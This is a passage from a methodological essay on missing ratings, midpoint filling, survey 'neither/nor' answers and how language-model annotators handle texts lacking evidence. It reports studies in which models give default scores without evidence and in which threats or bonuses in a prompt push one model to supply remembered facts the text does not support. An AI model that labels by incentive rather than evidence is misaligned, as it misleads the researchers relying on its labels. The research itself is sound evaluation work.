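$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_i\left[\hat\mu(x_i)+\frac{r_i\,\big(y_i-\hat\mu(x_i)\big)}{\hat\pi(x_i)}\right].$$

Here *r*ᵢ is 1 if item *i* is scored and 0 otherwise, π̂(*x*ᵢ) is the estimated probability that it is scored, and μ̂(*x*ᵢ) is its predicted score. The estimate approaches the true value in large samples if either the probabilities or the predictions are right, which explains the name.

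*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) tests this estimator on OpenAssistant, a public collection of 81,937 messages in 9,808 conversation trees. People had rated the messages for quality, creativity, humour and toxicity. Zeng and colleagues removed ratings by a rule that depended on the message's language, its content and whether a person or an assistant wrote it. The average of the remaining ratings was biased, and its confidence intervals missed the true mean. The doubly robust estimates were closer, though the interval for humour still missed the true mean until the calculation accounted for how similar messages within a conversation are. Because the deletions were MAR by construction, the experiment shows that the method works when its assumption holds, but not whether real users withhold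 ratings in this way.

Manski argues that MAR is rarely credible for data from passive observation, and that scientists perhaps agree on it only in an ideal randomised experiment. A pipeline designer can create a similar setting by choosing at random which failures to follow up. Suppose people score a random 50 of the 300 failed reviews and find a mean of 2. The estimated overall mean is then 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 3.4. If those scores have a standard deviation of 1, the follow-up adds a standard error of about 0.3 × 1/√50 = 0.04. This works even if the original failures were MNAR, as long as people can score all 50.

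### Multiple imputation and missingness indicators

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values. For a long review without a score, it might draw a 2 in the first copy of the dataset, a 4 in the second and a 3 in the third, based on the scores of other long reviews. The analyst runs the same analysis on every copy and averages the results. The uncertainty combines two sources:

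$$T = W + \left(1+\frac1K\right)B,$$

where *K* is the number of copies, *W* the average squared standard error within a copy, and *B* the variance of the estimates between copies. Suppose five copies give means of 3.79, 3.82, 3.78, 3.81 and 3.80, and *W* is 0.0012. Then *B* is 0.00025 and *T* is 0.0015, so the standard error is 0.039. Someone who analysed one copy as if all its scores were real would report 0.035. With midpoint fill, all copies would be identical and *B* would be zero.

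Standard multiple imputation also assumes MAR, and it needs an adequate imputation model. If that model leaves out the average bill, for example, the imputed scores will be too weakly related to the bill, and the slope will shrink much as it does with constant 3s. An analyst who suspects MNAR can shift the imputed scores, say down by one point, and check whether the conclusion still holds.

A missingness indicator is an extra column that contains 1 where the score is missing and 0 elsewhere. An analyst who uses price scores to predict whether customers return would enter both the filled score and the indicator:

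$$\text{return} = a + b\,y^* + c\,r^0,$$

where *r*⁰ is the indicator. The choice of fill value no longer affects the slope *b*. If the pipeline used 1 instead of 3, the coefficient *c* would absorb the difference. In this simple regression, *b* is the slope one would get from the scored reviews alone.

The method is less safe once the regression includes other variables. Suppose the analyst also includes the district, and restaurants in expensive districts charge unfair prices more often. The regression cannot adjust for price in reviews without a price score, so the coefficient for district absorbs part of the effect of price. This bias can arise even under MCAR. An indicator also does not help recover a mean, because it shows only which scores are missing, not what they would have been.

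### Worst-case bounds

One can also make no assumption about the hidden scores except that they lie on the scale. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026), in *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, restate bounds that go back to Manski's work. For a scale from 1 to *M*, the lowest possible mean puts a 1 in every gap and the highest puts an *M* there:

$$(1-p)\,s+p \;\le\; \text{true mean} \;\le\; (1-p)\,s+p\,M.$$

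In the restaurant example, the bounds are 2.8 + 0.3 = 3.1 and 2.8 + 1.5 = 4.3. The width is (*M* − 1)*p* = 1.2 points, and a larger sample will not reduce it unless the failure rate drops. All three true means in the table above lie inside these bounds, so the 700 scores are consistent with any of them.

Midpoint fill is defensible when someone must report a single mean and knows nothing about the hidden scores. The filled mean of 3.7 is exactly halfway between the bounds, so it can be off by at most 0.6, while the deletion estimate of 4.0 could be off by 0.9. This defence applies only to a mean reported together with its bounds, and does not justify the narrow confidence interval or the weakened correlations that come from analysing the filled column.

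Filling in the midpoint is also little help in comparing groups. The bounds are 3.7 to 4.1 for the English reviews and 2.8 to 4.4 for the Finnish ones, so the English mean could be anywhere from 0.7 points lower to 1.3 points higher than the Finnish mean. Filling puts the English mean 0.3 points higher, at the centre of this range, but the data do not determine which group rates prices as fairer.

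Researchers often dislike such wide ranges. Manski recounts that Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar worst-case analysis for surveys in 1954, and that Cochran later considered the resulting errors too large to be useful. Manski responds that stronger assumptions narrow the conclusions but make them less credible. An analyst can report both the wide range and a narrower one that rests on stronger assumptions. If people agree that the hidden scores average at least 2, for instance, the lower bound in the example rises from 3.1 to 3.4. With a failure rate of 2%, the original bounds would be only 0.08 points apart, and the choice of method would hardly matter for the overall mean.

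Chen and colleagues use language models to narrow the bounds. They study customers who leave no rating after a service chat, where the transcript still exists. A model reads every transcript and answers a question such as whether the agent solved the problem. Suppose 600 of 700 rated chats have a satisfied customer. The model answers "solved" for 90% of the satisfied customers and 20% of the dissatisfied ones. Among 300 unrated chats, it answers "solved" for 130. If the same percentages apply there, the number of satisfied customers *n* follows from

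$$0.9\,n+0.2\,(300-n)=130,$$

which gives *n* = 100. The overall share of satisfied customers is then 700 out of 1,000, or 70%. Deletion would give 86%, and counting every unrated customer as half satisfied would give 75%.

The model's answers can be inaccurate, but its error rates must be the same for rated and unrated chats with equally satisfied customers and similar recorded characteristics. On a five-point scale, a yes-or-no answer gives too few equations to determine all the hidden scores, so the method usually yields a range. In partly simulated experiments with real customer-service dialogues, these ranges were about 89% narrower than the worst-case bounds. The assumption about error rates cannot be tested with the observed data, so Chen and colleagues also show how the range widens if that assumption is somewhat wrong.

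### Missing answers in tests of language models

A low overall failure rate can hide large gaps. *SlopBench* (2026), which ranks eighteen models by how repetitive their writing is, lacks only 1.15% of its outputs. But GPT-5.6 Luna accounts for 77 of the 232 missing outputs, all in workplace chat, where it lacks more than a quarter of its 270 outputs. *SlopBench* averages only the available outputs. When it recalculated the ranking using only the scenarios that all models had completed, the top and bottom stayed the same and seven models in the middle changed places. This check compares all models on the same scenarios, but those scenarios may not represent the ones left out.

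Even a moderate share of missing answers can matter when the effect being studied is small. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) asked twelve models for yes-or-no verdicts, such as whether a piece of code was ready for use, and tested whether a history of earlier verdicts influenced the next one. Of 84,088 answers, 7.09% contained no readable verdict. The rate was 9.71% without a history and 6.29% after a history of mostly "no", so the verdicts were not missing completely at random.

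Without the unreadable answers, the effect was −0.17 standard deviations. Temkit gave every unreadable answer the verdict that would weaken the effect most, which reduced it to −0.025. The opposite choice strengthened it to −0.32. The effect stays negative in both cases, but its size could be anywhere from close to zero to almost twice the original estimate. Temkit considers both extremes implausible because all the unreadable answers would have to push the result the same way.

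*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026), a benchmark of whether models know their own limits, compares several treatments of missing answers for one result. Deletion and weighting both gave 72.9%, counting missing answers as incorrect gave 55.5%, and bounds that allow for answers missing not at random ran from 12.3% to 77.8%. The agreement between deletion and weighting is weaker support than it seems, because weighting corrects only for the recorded variables used in the weights, so both methods can miss the same cause of failure.

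None of these analyses is possible once a pipeline has overwritten the gaps. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) keeps missing records as missing and states that none of them silently counts as an observed number. A placeholder is harmless if the software ignores it. Qu and colleagues, for example, code a correct answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and a missing one as 0, the midpoint, but their measure of fit adds up only the observed entries.

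### When the gap hides no score

All of these methods estimate a value that exists but that nobody recorded. In the study by Chen and colleagues, this is the rating a customer would have given. But when a review praises the soup and never mentions prices, whether an unrecorded price score exists depends on the question.

If the question is how fair the restaurant's prices are, or what this customer thinks of them, a true score exists, and missing-data theory applies with all its assumptions. Customers may mention prices mainly when they find them outrageous or remarkably low. If so, the scores of customers who don't mention prices might average close to 3, and filling in 3 would bias the mean only slightly. But the analyst would need evidence for this, such as a survey of those customers.

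If the question is what the review says about prices, "nothing" is a complete observation with no underlying score. The bias *p*(*m* − *h*) is undefined here because *h* doesn't exist. Weighting by content also fails, because a review that never mentions prices has no chance of receiving a score that its text supports. Some of Temkit's unreadable answers may be similar. Two models, Qwen3 30B and Claude Opus 4.6, gave replies along the lines of "this depends", and forcing a yes or no would replace such a reply with a verdict the model never gave.

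For questions about what texts say, silence should therefore be its own category, and analysts should report both coverage and the mean score among texts that address the topic. If 700 of 1,000 reviews mention prices and their scores average 4, coverage is 70% and the mean is 4.0. If 90% of English reviews and 60% of Finnish reviews mention prices, both with a mean of 4, the groups differ in how often customers mention prices but not in how fair they say the prices are. Filling in the midpoint for the other reviews would create a 0.3-point difference in the mean fairness scores.

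The methods above still apply to failed scores, so the pipeline has to store them separately from silent reviews. Suppose 250 of the 300 empty cells come from silent reviews and 50 from refusals, and all 50 refused reviews mention prices. The mean among the 750 reviews that mention prices is then at least (700 × 4 + 50 × 1)/750 = 3.80 and at most (700 × 4 + 50 × 5)/750 = 4.07. Treating all 300 empty cells as hidden scores would give a range from 3.1 to 4.3.

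## What survey respondents mean by the middle answer

Survey researchers face the same ambiguity when a person answers "neither agree nor disagree", but they can ask that person what the answer meant. For decades they mostly compared questionnaires instead, as in split-ballot experiments, where one random group gets a question with a middle option and another gets the same question without it. Suzer Gurtekin (2022), in *Effect of Branching Middle Responses in Dichotomous Polar Scales in Web Surveys*, reports that 11% to 49% of respondents in telephone surveys choose a middle option they would not have volunteered.

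Some of these people may really hold a middle view, in which case a questionnaire without the option forces them to take a side. Others may lean one way but pick the middle to save effort. The psychologist Jon Krosnick calls this satisficing, or settling for an acceptable answer instead of working out the best one. Others may have no opinion and pick the middle to avoid saying "don't know". A split-ballot experiment can't separate these groups, because all of them choose the middle more often when it is offered.

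### Asking people what they meant

Sturgis, Roberts and Smith (2012), in *Middle alternatives revisited*, asked respondents directly what they meant by the middle answer. In April and May 2008, interviewers visited 3,113 people across mainland Britain and showed each person a card with one of three questions, chosen at random. The questions were how satisfied they were with the European Commission's performance, how important it was for Britain to be at the forefront of nanotechnology, and whether the advantages of genetically modified (GM) foods outweigh any dangers. Each card listed five answers, with a "neither/nor" option in the middle. "Don't know" was not on the card, but interviewers recorded it if someone volunteered it.

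Everyone who chose "neither/nor" then heard a follow-up question with three answers: "I don't really have an opinion on this issue", "I have an opinion which is right in the middle on this issue", or neither of these. People who picked the last answer explained themselves in their own words, and trained coders sorted the explanations.

| Question | Chose "neither/nor" | Confirmed a middle opinion | Said they had no opinion | No opinion after coding |
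|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | 312 of 1,029 | 16% | 65% | 79% |
| Nanotechnology | 125 of 1,031 | 13% | 66% | 84% |
| GM foods | 289 of 1,053 | 25% | 53% | 69% |

A few coding decisions are debatable. Three people said the Commission does not have Britain's interests at heart, which sounds like dissatisfaction, but the coders counted them as neutral. These cases hardly affect the result, because most people without an opinion had already said so at the first follow-up.

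The wording of the middle option helps explain these figures. Someone who has never heard of nanotechnology considers it neither important nor unimportant, so that answer is literally true for them. Many older split-ballot experiments used middle options that state a position, such as keeping marijuana laws "the same as now". Sturgis and colleagues argue that findings about such options may not apply to the "neither/nor" label that most surveys now use.

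When asked about the Commission, 29% of respondents volunteered "don't know". Adding the 246 hidden "don't knows" among the middle answers raises the share without an opinion to 52% and leaves only about 6% of the sample with a middle view. On a scale from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied), the published counts give an average of 2.63 with the hidden "don't knows" scored as 3 and 2.45 without them, so including them understates the dissatisfaction of people who had an opinion.

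### The effect on a regression

Sturgis and colleagues also used an ordered logit regression to predict satisfaction with the Commission from sex, age, political interest, education and other traits. This model estimates how each trait shifts the odds of a more favourable answer. They first ran it on 735 people, treating every "neither/nor" as the middle of the scale. They then ran it on 479 people, leaving out those whose "neither/nor" had turned out not to be a middle view.

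In the first version, men were significantly more positive than women. A man's odds of giving a more favourable answer were about 35% higher than those of a comparable woman (coefficient 0.30). In the second version, his odds were about 20% higher (coefficient 0.18), and the difference was no longer significant. Political interest went from borderline significant to not significant, but its coefficient hardly changed (from 0.12 to 0.11).

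The smaller sample explains part of this, as Sturgis and colleagues acknowledge. For political interest, the smaller sample explains nearly all of it. Even the drop for men is smaller than the standard error of either estimate, so the two versions don't establish that the true difference between men and women changed. But an analyst could still publish a different conclusion depending on how the middle answers are coded. Coding hidden "don't knows" as 3 can also be expected to distort the results, because it works like filling in missing answers with the midpoint. The other answers average 2.45, so any trait that is more common among the hidden "don't knows" will seem to go with satisfaction.

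### Saving face or saving effort

Sturgis and colleagues think that many people without an opinion say "neither/nor" instead of "don't know" to avoid looking ignorant. If so, this should be most common among people who feel they ought to have an opinion. Of the people with a hidden "don't know" about the Commission, 46% called themselves fairly or very interested in politics, compared with 30% of those who had volunteered "don't know". For GM foods, where the question was about interest in science, the figures were 36% and 24%. The difference for nanotechnology was in the same direction but was not significant.

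This pattern fits embarrassment better than laziness, but nobody measured embarrassment. Interested people might simply be more willing to follow the interviewer's instruction to choose an answer from the card. To test this, Sturgis and colleagues put the Commission and GM questions to a new sample of 2,084 people in October 2008 and added "don't know" to the card for a random half.

On the Commission question, the explicit "don't know" option raised "don't know" answers from 24% to 31%. The increase came from people who would otherwise have said they were satisfied or dissatisfied, while the share choosing "neither/nor" stayed at about 24%. On the GM foods question, the option changed little. Sturgis and colleagues conclude that the option did not reduce hidden "don't knows", though their counts are consistent with a small reduction. Hidden "don't knows" made up 19.7% of respondents without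 the option and 17.8% with it for the Commission, and 19.8% and 17.3% for GM foods. Drops of this size could easily be chance, and even if they are real, most of the hidden answers remained.

The extra "don't knows" on the Commission have two possible explanations. Some people who had an opinion may have chosen the new option because it was easier than giving one. Or people without an opinion may have been picking a side at random when the card lacked that option.

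Respondents could also have been saving effort when they answered the follow-up question. It had no option for someone who leaned slightly towards one side, and "I don't really have an opinion" is a quick way to end the topic. Some respondents counted as having no opinion may therefore have had a weak one.

### Do people in the middle belong there?

An earlier set of experiments seems to contradict this conclusion. Malhotra, Krosnick and Thomas (2009), in *Optimal Design of Branching Questions to Measure Bipolar Constructs*, asked Americans whether they approved of President George W. Bush's job performance, disapproved, or neither. People who chose "neither" then said whether they leaned one way. If many of them had chosen "neither" to save effort, sorting them by their lean should have made the scale more accurate.

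Malhotra and colleagues measured accuracy by checking how well the answers predicted related ones, such as the percentage of Bush's public statements that a respondent considered honest. Sorting the middle group by which side they leaned toward did not improve the predictions in an online survey of 881 people, and made them significantly worse in a telephone survey of 675. Asking people who had taken a side how strongly they felt did improve the predictions. Two older surveys with vaguer middle options gave similar results. The researchers concluded that people who placed themselves at the midpoint "belonged there".

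Sturgis and colleagues reply that this rules out only one of the alternatives. People with no opinion of the president have no real lean to report, so asking which way they lean would add noise, as it would for people exactly in the middle. The topics also differed. Most Americans had some opinion of their president in 2006, while about half of the British sample had no opinion of the Commission.

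Malhotra and colleagues had an external criterion, a separate measurement that shows whether recoding an answer makes it more accurate. The British study had none, and Sturgis and colleagues say that without one they can only assume that the original data are biased. They also deliberately chose obscure topics to find enough people without opinions, and they describe their questions as limiting cases. The 79% figure therefore shows how bad the problem can get and is not an estimate for surveys in general.

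Neither side recommends dropping the middle option. In *Middle Alternatives and Measurement Validity*, Wang and Krosnick (2020) examined six telephone surveys and found that forcing people to pick a side lowered data quality for several kinds of question. Asking people who chose "neither good nor bad" whether they leaned to one side or were genuinely in the middle produced only a marginally significant improvement.

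### Later experiments

What respondents mean by the middle answer seems to depend heavily on the topic. Kankaraš and Capecchi (2024), in *Neither agree nor disagree*, studied personality questionnaires, where people describe themselves and so usually have some basis for an answer. They gave 1,606 Americans the same items twice, once with a neutral option and once without. When the neutral option was missing, more than 90% of those who had chosen it picked the mild "agree" or "disagree" next to it, and the rest picked an extreme.

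Kankaraš and Capecchi take this as evidence that most people use the neutral option properly. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person who is guessing would probably also avoid the extremes. The answers of those who had chosen the neutral option also leaned the same way as everyone else's. On items about confidence in one's own abilities, where most people agree, they mostly agreed too, so their average position was somewhat above the midpoint. The neutral option worked worst on questions about honesty and how people treat others, and Kankaraš and Capecchi suspect that some respondents used it to avoid an unflattering answer. This face-saving differs from the kind in the British study, since these people presumably know whether they lie or cheat.

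The middle option's label also matters. Stefkovics and Höhne (2024), in *Examining the Link between the 'Middle Means Typical' Heuristic and Answer Behavior*, put four statements about personality to 4,679 members of a German panel. Depending on the statement, 20% to 41% chose the middle option when it was labelled "It depends", compared with 13% to 27% when it was labelled "Neither/nor". The other labels changed slightly too, so the middle wording may not explain the whole difference. No more than 3% ever chose "Don't know", which was available throughout.

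A middle answer can also have consequences even if it doesn't express a middle view. In *Why neutrality isn't neutral when it comes to democracy*, Hall, Solomon and Leigh analysed surveys in which Americans judged undemocratic practices, such as making it harder for political opponents to vote. They report that about half of Americans gave a neutral answer on at least one such practice. Only 8% supported making it harder for opponents to vote, and earlier researchers had tended to assume that everyone else opposed it. In an experiment with hypothetical candidates, however, people who were neutral about a practice didn't punish candidates who endorsed it, unlike people who opposed it.

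In *The overlooked threat of democratic neutrality in the USA*, some people explained their neutral answers by saying they felt unsure or poorly informed, some said it depended on the situation, and others were fed up with politics. Hall and colleagues treat all of these as meaningful attitudes. The voting experiment fits that reading, but it also fits a lack of opinion, since someone who has never thought about polling places has no reason to punish a candidate for closing them. The experiment does show that counting neutral answers as opposition was a mistake.

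Some questionnaires offer no middle option. Elkjær and Wlezien (2024), in *Estimating public opinion from surveys*, asked 4,810 Americans whether they supported or opposed eight policies, and gave a random half of them a "don't know" option. Everyone could skip questions. People without the option skipped 10 of 19,240 questions, while those with it answered "don't know" or skipped 15% of the time, and 38.5% of them chose "don't know" on the estate tax. One respondent who first said "don't know" about that tax and then had to take a side wrote to the researchers that the second answer was "forced and therefore invalid".

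If people without an opinion guess at random, their answers should pull the result towards an even split. Across all respondents, the pull was only about one percentage point on average and not statistically significant. It was stronger among those who knew least about politics. Without a "don't know" option, this group split almost evenly over whether to keep the estate tax. When the option was offered, only 39% of those who took a side wanted to keep the tax. On three of the eight policies, the least informed did not shift as expected, so some people may have relied on a rule of thumb instead of guessing.

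### What carries over to language models

An ambiguous label is part of the question, so it can mislead any annotator. If a restaurant review never mentions price, the label "neither fair nor unfair" is literally true, because the review doesn't call the prices either one. A language model could choose that label after reading the review correctly. The British study makes this plausible, but it doesn't show how often a given model does it.

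When forced to choose, both people and models will usually pick one of the permitted answers. But Elkjær and Wlezien's results are a reason not to assume which one, because their respondents did not always move towards an even split. A model that has to guess might favour 3, or it might favour 4 because most restaurant reviews are positive.

Showing that a model gives the middle score out of embarrassment would take separate evidence. Models learn from human writing and often from human ratings of their answers, so they might reproduce a face-saving pattern, whatever its cause. An experimenter could tell the model in one prompt that good annotators often answer "cannot tell", and in another that they rarely do. If the share of 3s changed for reviews that lack the relevant evidence, that would show that the prompt's description of good work affects the model's scores, but it wouldn't show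 embarrassment.

People may tire during a long interview, but a model that scores each review in a separate call carries nothing over from one review to the next. If a pipeline puts 50 reviews into one prompt, the later scores might be less reliable. Shuffling the reviews would show whether 3s become more common towards the end, but the length of the prompt would be a more likely cause than anything like fatigue.

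Researchers can also copy the follow-up question by asking the judge whether a 3 meant mixed evidence or none. The reply may be a rationalisation, like any LLM explanation, but a person can check it by reading the restaurant review to see whether the customer mentioned the prices. Nobody could look up what respondents to the British survey thought of the European Commission.

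## What language models record when the text is silent

In October 2026, Wang and Song tested what three language models do when the relevant evidence is left out. In the applicant test, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna each rated the leadership suitability of about 1,000 people whose notes contained only an ordinary invented name and a few hobbies. On a scale of 1 to 10, Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave an average rating of 5.00, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave 1.08 and GPT-5.6 Luna gave 4.70.

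### Three defaults for the same kind of note

Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave virtually every applicant a 5, one of the two whole numbers next to the midpoint of 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash averaged 1.08, so more than 90% of its whole-number ratings must have been 1s, the bottom of the scale. GPT-5.6 Luna's average of 4.70 is harder to interpret because it could come from a mixture of 4s and 5s or from many 5s and a few 1s.

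These defaults can change a dataset considerably. Suppose a company screens 1,000 applicants, of whom 700 describe relevant experience and average 7 with every model, while the other 300 list only hobbies. The overall average is then 6.4 with Claude Sonnet 5.5, 6.3 with GPT-5.6 Luna and 5.2 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. If the company interviews everyone who scores at least 5, it will interview nearly all of those 300 if it uses Claude Sonnet 5.5 and hardly any if it uses Gemini 3.8 Flash.

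In their prompt, Wang and Song told the models to choose "cannot_determine" whenever the note contained too little information for a label. But they also required a whole number in the leadership field, so a model could not abstain there without breaking the format.

The 1s may be justified, because people who have run an organisation usually mention it when they apply to run another. Leaving it out could therefore be evidence against them, just as the health inspector's not mentioning mice suggests there were none. However, we can't tell from the prompt who wrote the notes or what they were supposed to include. A 1 might also mean only that the note contains no evidence of suitability, but because the scale defines 1 as "not suitable", anyone who reads the dataset will take it as a judgment of the applicant.

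Ratings of more detailed notes would help to interpret the 5s. In one such note, the applicant is a 58-year-old plumber in Winnipeg with a modest income. If Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave the plumber a 3 and the hobbyist a 5, its 5 would seem to mean "don't know". If it gave both a 5, it might not be using the scale at all. For the more detailed notes, Wang and Song report only how the ratings changed when they altered the name or added a sentence.

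The three averages were the baseline for a test of the influence of famous names. They come from one question on one scale, with short template notes and a single answer per prompt. They show that the models' defaults differed on this task. Further tests would be needed to find out whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 also picks the middle of the scale when the scale runs from 1 to 7, or when the question is about honesty.

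The defaults also differed in how easily irrelevant details moved them:

| Hobby-only note | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating with an ordinary name | 5.00 | 1.08 | 4.70 |
| Change if the applicant has a celebrity's name | 0.00 | +0.28 | +0.22 |
| Change if the applicant once met a celebrity at an airport | −0.01 | 0.00 | +0.19 |

Wang and Song explored 300 of the celebrities, fixed their hypotheses, and then tested them on the other 695. The name effect replicated for Gemini 3.8 Flash. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it shrank to 0.15 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The airport effect replicated, but it is hard to explain as a general benefit of fame, because the same sentence lowered the model's ratings of detailed notes by 0.25 points.

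All these changes are small compared with the four-point gap between the models' defaults. They are also averages. If one applicant in 14 gained four points from a famous name and the rest gained nothing, the average would rise by about 0.28.

### Remembered facts instead of a middle value

When a text names a famous person but leaves out a detail, a model can also supply that detail from what it learned about the person in training. Wang and Song call this a memory shortcut. To measure it, they chose 995 of the most-viewed people on English Wikipedia and gave each up to four control names: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one that differed from the full name by a single edit, and one unrelated invented name. They put the celebrity's name and its controls into identical short texts about an ordinary person. The models labelled the person's occupation, age bracket,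 country and gender, and could answer "cannot_determine" in any field.

Some texts contradicted the facts about the celebrity, for instance by describing a plumber in Winnipeg. No model ever gave the celebrity's facts instead of those in the text, even when the text only hinted at the occupation by saying that the person fixed leaking pipes.

Other texts left the facts out and mentioned something else, such as the person joining a choir. For these texts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash answered "cannot_determine" for every occupation, age and country. GPT-5.6 Luna supplied the celebrity's occupation 17.0 percentage points more often for the famous name than for the invented one. The difference was 14.9 points for age and 6.8 points for country.

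The other two models abstained even though, when asked directly, Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 93% of the celebrities and Gemini 3.8 Flash 99%, about the same as GPT-5.6 Luna. Recognition still seems necessary for the shortcut. GPT-5.6 Luna made no unsupported guesses for names that shared only a first name or a surname with a celebrity, and it used remembered facts for only about 1% of the near misses. The occupation effect was largest, at 30.7 points, for people with sustained attention on Wikipedia, compared with 7.3 points for people whose page views had spiked in a single month.

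The age field is the closest comparison to the leadership rating, because its five brackets are in order and have a middle. When a name shared only its first or last part with a celebrity's, GPT-5.6 Luna answered "cannot_determine" rather than choosing the middle bracket. The same model put hobbyists near the middle of the leadership scale. The leadership rating had no abstention option, which may explain the difference, but the two questions also differ in other ways. A fair test would ask for the leadership rating with and without that option.

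Of the labels that GPT-5.6 Luna supplied for celebrity names without evidence, 98.6% were true but, as with Sheryl Crow, invalid because the text didn't support them. A researcher using these labels to measure how often short biographies reveal someone's occupation would count 167 of the 995 texts with celebrity names, when none of them reveals it. Texts about famous people would also appear to disclose more than texts about unknown people, although the wording is identical. An ordinary person named Sheryl Crow could be recorded as an entertainer.

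Remembered facts differ from person to person, so they add variation that looks like real information. Constant 3s weaken the relationship between a score and other variables, but remembered facts could strengthen it if the model has also learned how those variables go together in the celebrity's life. For example, a model that fills in both occupation and country from memory would reproduce the real pattern among celebrities even when the texts mention neither.

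All three models often guessed gender even though they could abstain. When a name was the text's only clue, Gemini 3.8 Flash abstained 93% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5.5 86% and GPT-5.6 Luna 68%. Wang and Song treat these guesses as violations of the codebook. But a first name carries information about gender, and the prompt allowed labels that a text "clearly implies", so a codebook should specify whether names count as evidence.

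### Threats and rewards in the instructions

Wang and Song tested three additions to the annotation prompt on the texts without facts. The first warned that experts would check the labels and that annotators with low accuracy would be removed from the project. The second promised a bonus for every label other than "cannot_determine". The third told the model to work as fast as it could.

For GPT-5.6 Luna, the threat increased the occupation effect by 8.7 points, from 17.0 to 25.7, and the bonus increased it by 12.4 points, to 29.3. The speed instruction added only 3.0 points. Across occupation, age and country, the number of unsupported labels rose from 359 to 617 with the threat and 672 with the bonus. More than 97% of these labels were still true of the celebrity. The other two models hardly changed on these fields.

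The result for the bonus is unsurprising, since the prompt rewards exactly the answers that the codebook forbids. The threat is more worrying because it looks like good practice. Wang and Song argue that if a model interprets accuracy as factual truth, supplying recalled facts is a sensible response, because those facts are nearly always right. But the model could also have treated "cannot_determine" as an answer that a strict checker would mark as wrong. Either way, Wang and Song recommend that prompts define accuracy as agreement with the text, though none of the instructions they tested did this.

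The same sentence can also have opposite effects on different models. On gender, the bonus sentence lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's abstention rate from 68% to 51% but raised Claude Sonnet 5.5's from 86% to 93%. Wang and Song did not add these sentences to the applicant prompts, so it is unknown whether a threat would make Claude Sonnet 5.5 give fewer 5s.

### Two safeguards and their cost

Wang and Song also tried two ways to prevent memory shortcuts. The first was a reminder that the person in the text might share a name with a public figure but was not that figure. The second replaced the name with a placeholder. Each reduced the effect on occupation, age and country to zero, and accuracy on texts that did state these facts stayed at 99% or higher.

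The reminder lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy at labelling gender from 86% to 78% on texts with pronouns that revealed the gender, and raised its abstention rate from 8% to 11%. If both figures cover the same texts, the extra abstentions explain less than half of the lost accuracy, so the reminder may also have caused wrong labels. Replacing names with placeholders removed a distraction from the pronouns, and all three models then labelled gender correctly every time.

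Placeholders have drawbacks that these figures don't show. The software has to find every name, which is harder in a newspaper archive than in a template with one name. Placeholders are also useless when the researcher wants to measure the person's identity.

A third approach labels each text twice, once with the name and once with a placeholder, and uses the placeholder label when the two disagree. It requires two calls per text. For GPT-5.6 Luna, it flagged 12.5% of the items and raised overall accuracy from 96.5% to 99.9%. On texts that contained the evidence, the false alarm rate was at most 1% for all three models.

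None of these methods gives the models more evidence. With the name removed, the applicant note still mentions only bread and a dog, and the prompt still requires a number from 1 to 10. The safeguards can stop a famous name from changing a default value, but the models would still give a 5 or a 1 without evidence.

### Models that score despite an option to abstain

Other experiments suggest that not all models abstain as perfectly as Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did on occupation, age and country. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) reports a medical multiple-choice test in which the correct answer was missing from the list and "insufficient information" was available. The best model, GPT-4o, chose that option in only 38% of cases. The models in this test are older, and the task differs from annotating a silent text. A patient's case may contain plenty of evidence for a diagnosis missing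 from the list, which could lead a model to choose the nearest alternative.

In *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing how models rate silent texts. They asked 22 models to place 23,228 arguments from the British television debate *Question Time* on a scale from 0 (left) to 100 (right), or to answer "NA" if an argument had no political content. They concluded that the smaller models were incapable of using "NA". Some models gave a position to remarks such as "I agree".

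Robinson and colleagues responded with a group of 12 models, but their stated rule for choosing them seems poorly suited to the problem. The rule keeps any model that gave more positions than "NA" answers, so a model that never answered "NA" would pass.

People can also find it difficult to decide whether a remark has political content. Robinson and colleagues had three people judge each of 1,000 arguments, and all three agreed on only 48.5% of them. Three people guessing at random between two labels would all agree on 25%. Context is one reason for the difficulty, since "I agree" expresses no political position on its own but could express one if the previous speaker had called for lower taxes. A test of defaults therefore needs clearly silent texts, like the hobby notes, as well as borderline texts from real data.

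### Defaults that the prompt dictates

Some researchers tell the model what to record when evidence is missing. In *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, Jo, Kim and Hee (2026) had five models score 1,700 sentences from US news for political leaning. They prompted the models to give the neutral midpoint when evidence was absent, balanced or unclear. Under that instruction, the midpoint is the correct score for both a sentence about a storm and a sentence that presents both parties' views.

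When someone averages the scores by news outlet, the midpoints given under this rule can create a gap between outlets, as with the English and Finnish restaurant reviews. An outlet that covers more sport and weather will seem closer to the centre than another outlet, even if its political sentences lean just as far.

Jo and colleagues studied how the choice of scale affects scores and found that scores for political leaning were fairly stable. When they changed one feature of the scale, 13% to 15% of the texts moved between the left, centre and right thirds. The midpoint rule may contribute to this stability, because it assigns a sentence without evidence to the centre third on every scale. Counting these sentences separately would show how much the rule contributes.

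Toxicity ratings were much less stable, with 29% to 40% of texts changing category. When a text contains nothing toxic, such as a comment about growing tomatoes, the lowest score is usually accurate. But on scales with negative numbers, the models appeared to use the central 0 for "not toxic", as in the study by Vaugrante and Hagendorff. Jo and colleagues therefore recommend scales without negative numbers for qualities that range from absent to strong.

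A prompt can also make the lowest score the default. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (Lin, 2026) combined 11 open models with different prompts and scoring methods to create 880 raters for 189 interviews. Most raters scored eight symptoms from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day) and flagged a person whose total reached 10. One of the five prompts told the model to rate only symptoms the person explicitly reported and to rate undiscussed ones as absent. That prompt lowered the median share of people flagged by 27 percentage points compared with the other prompts.

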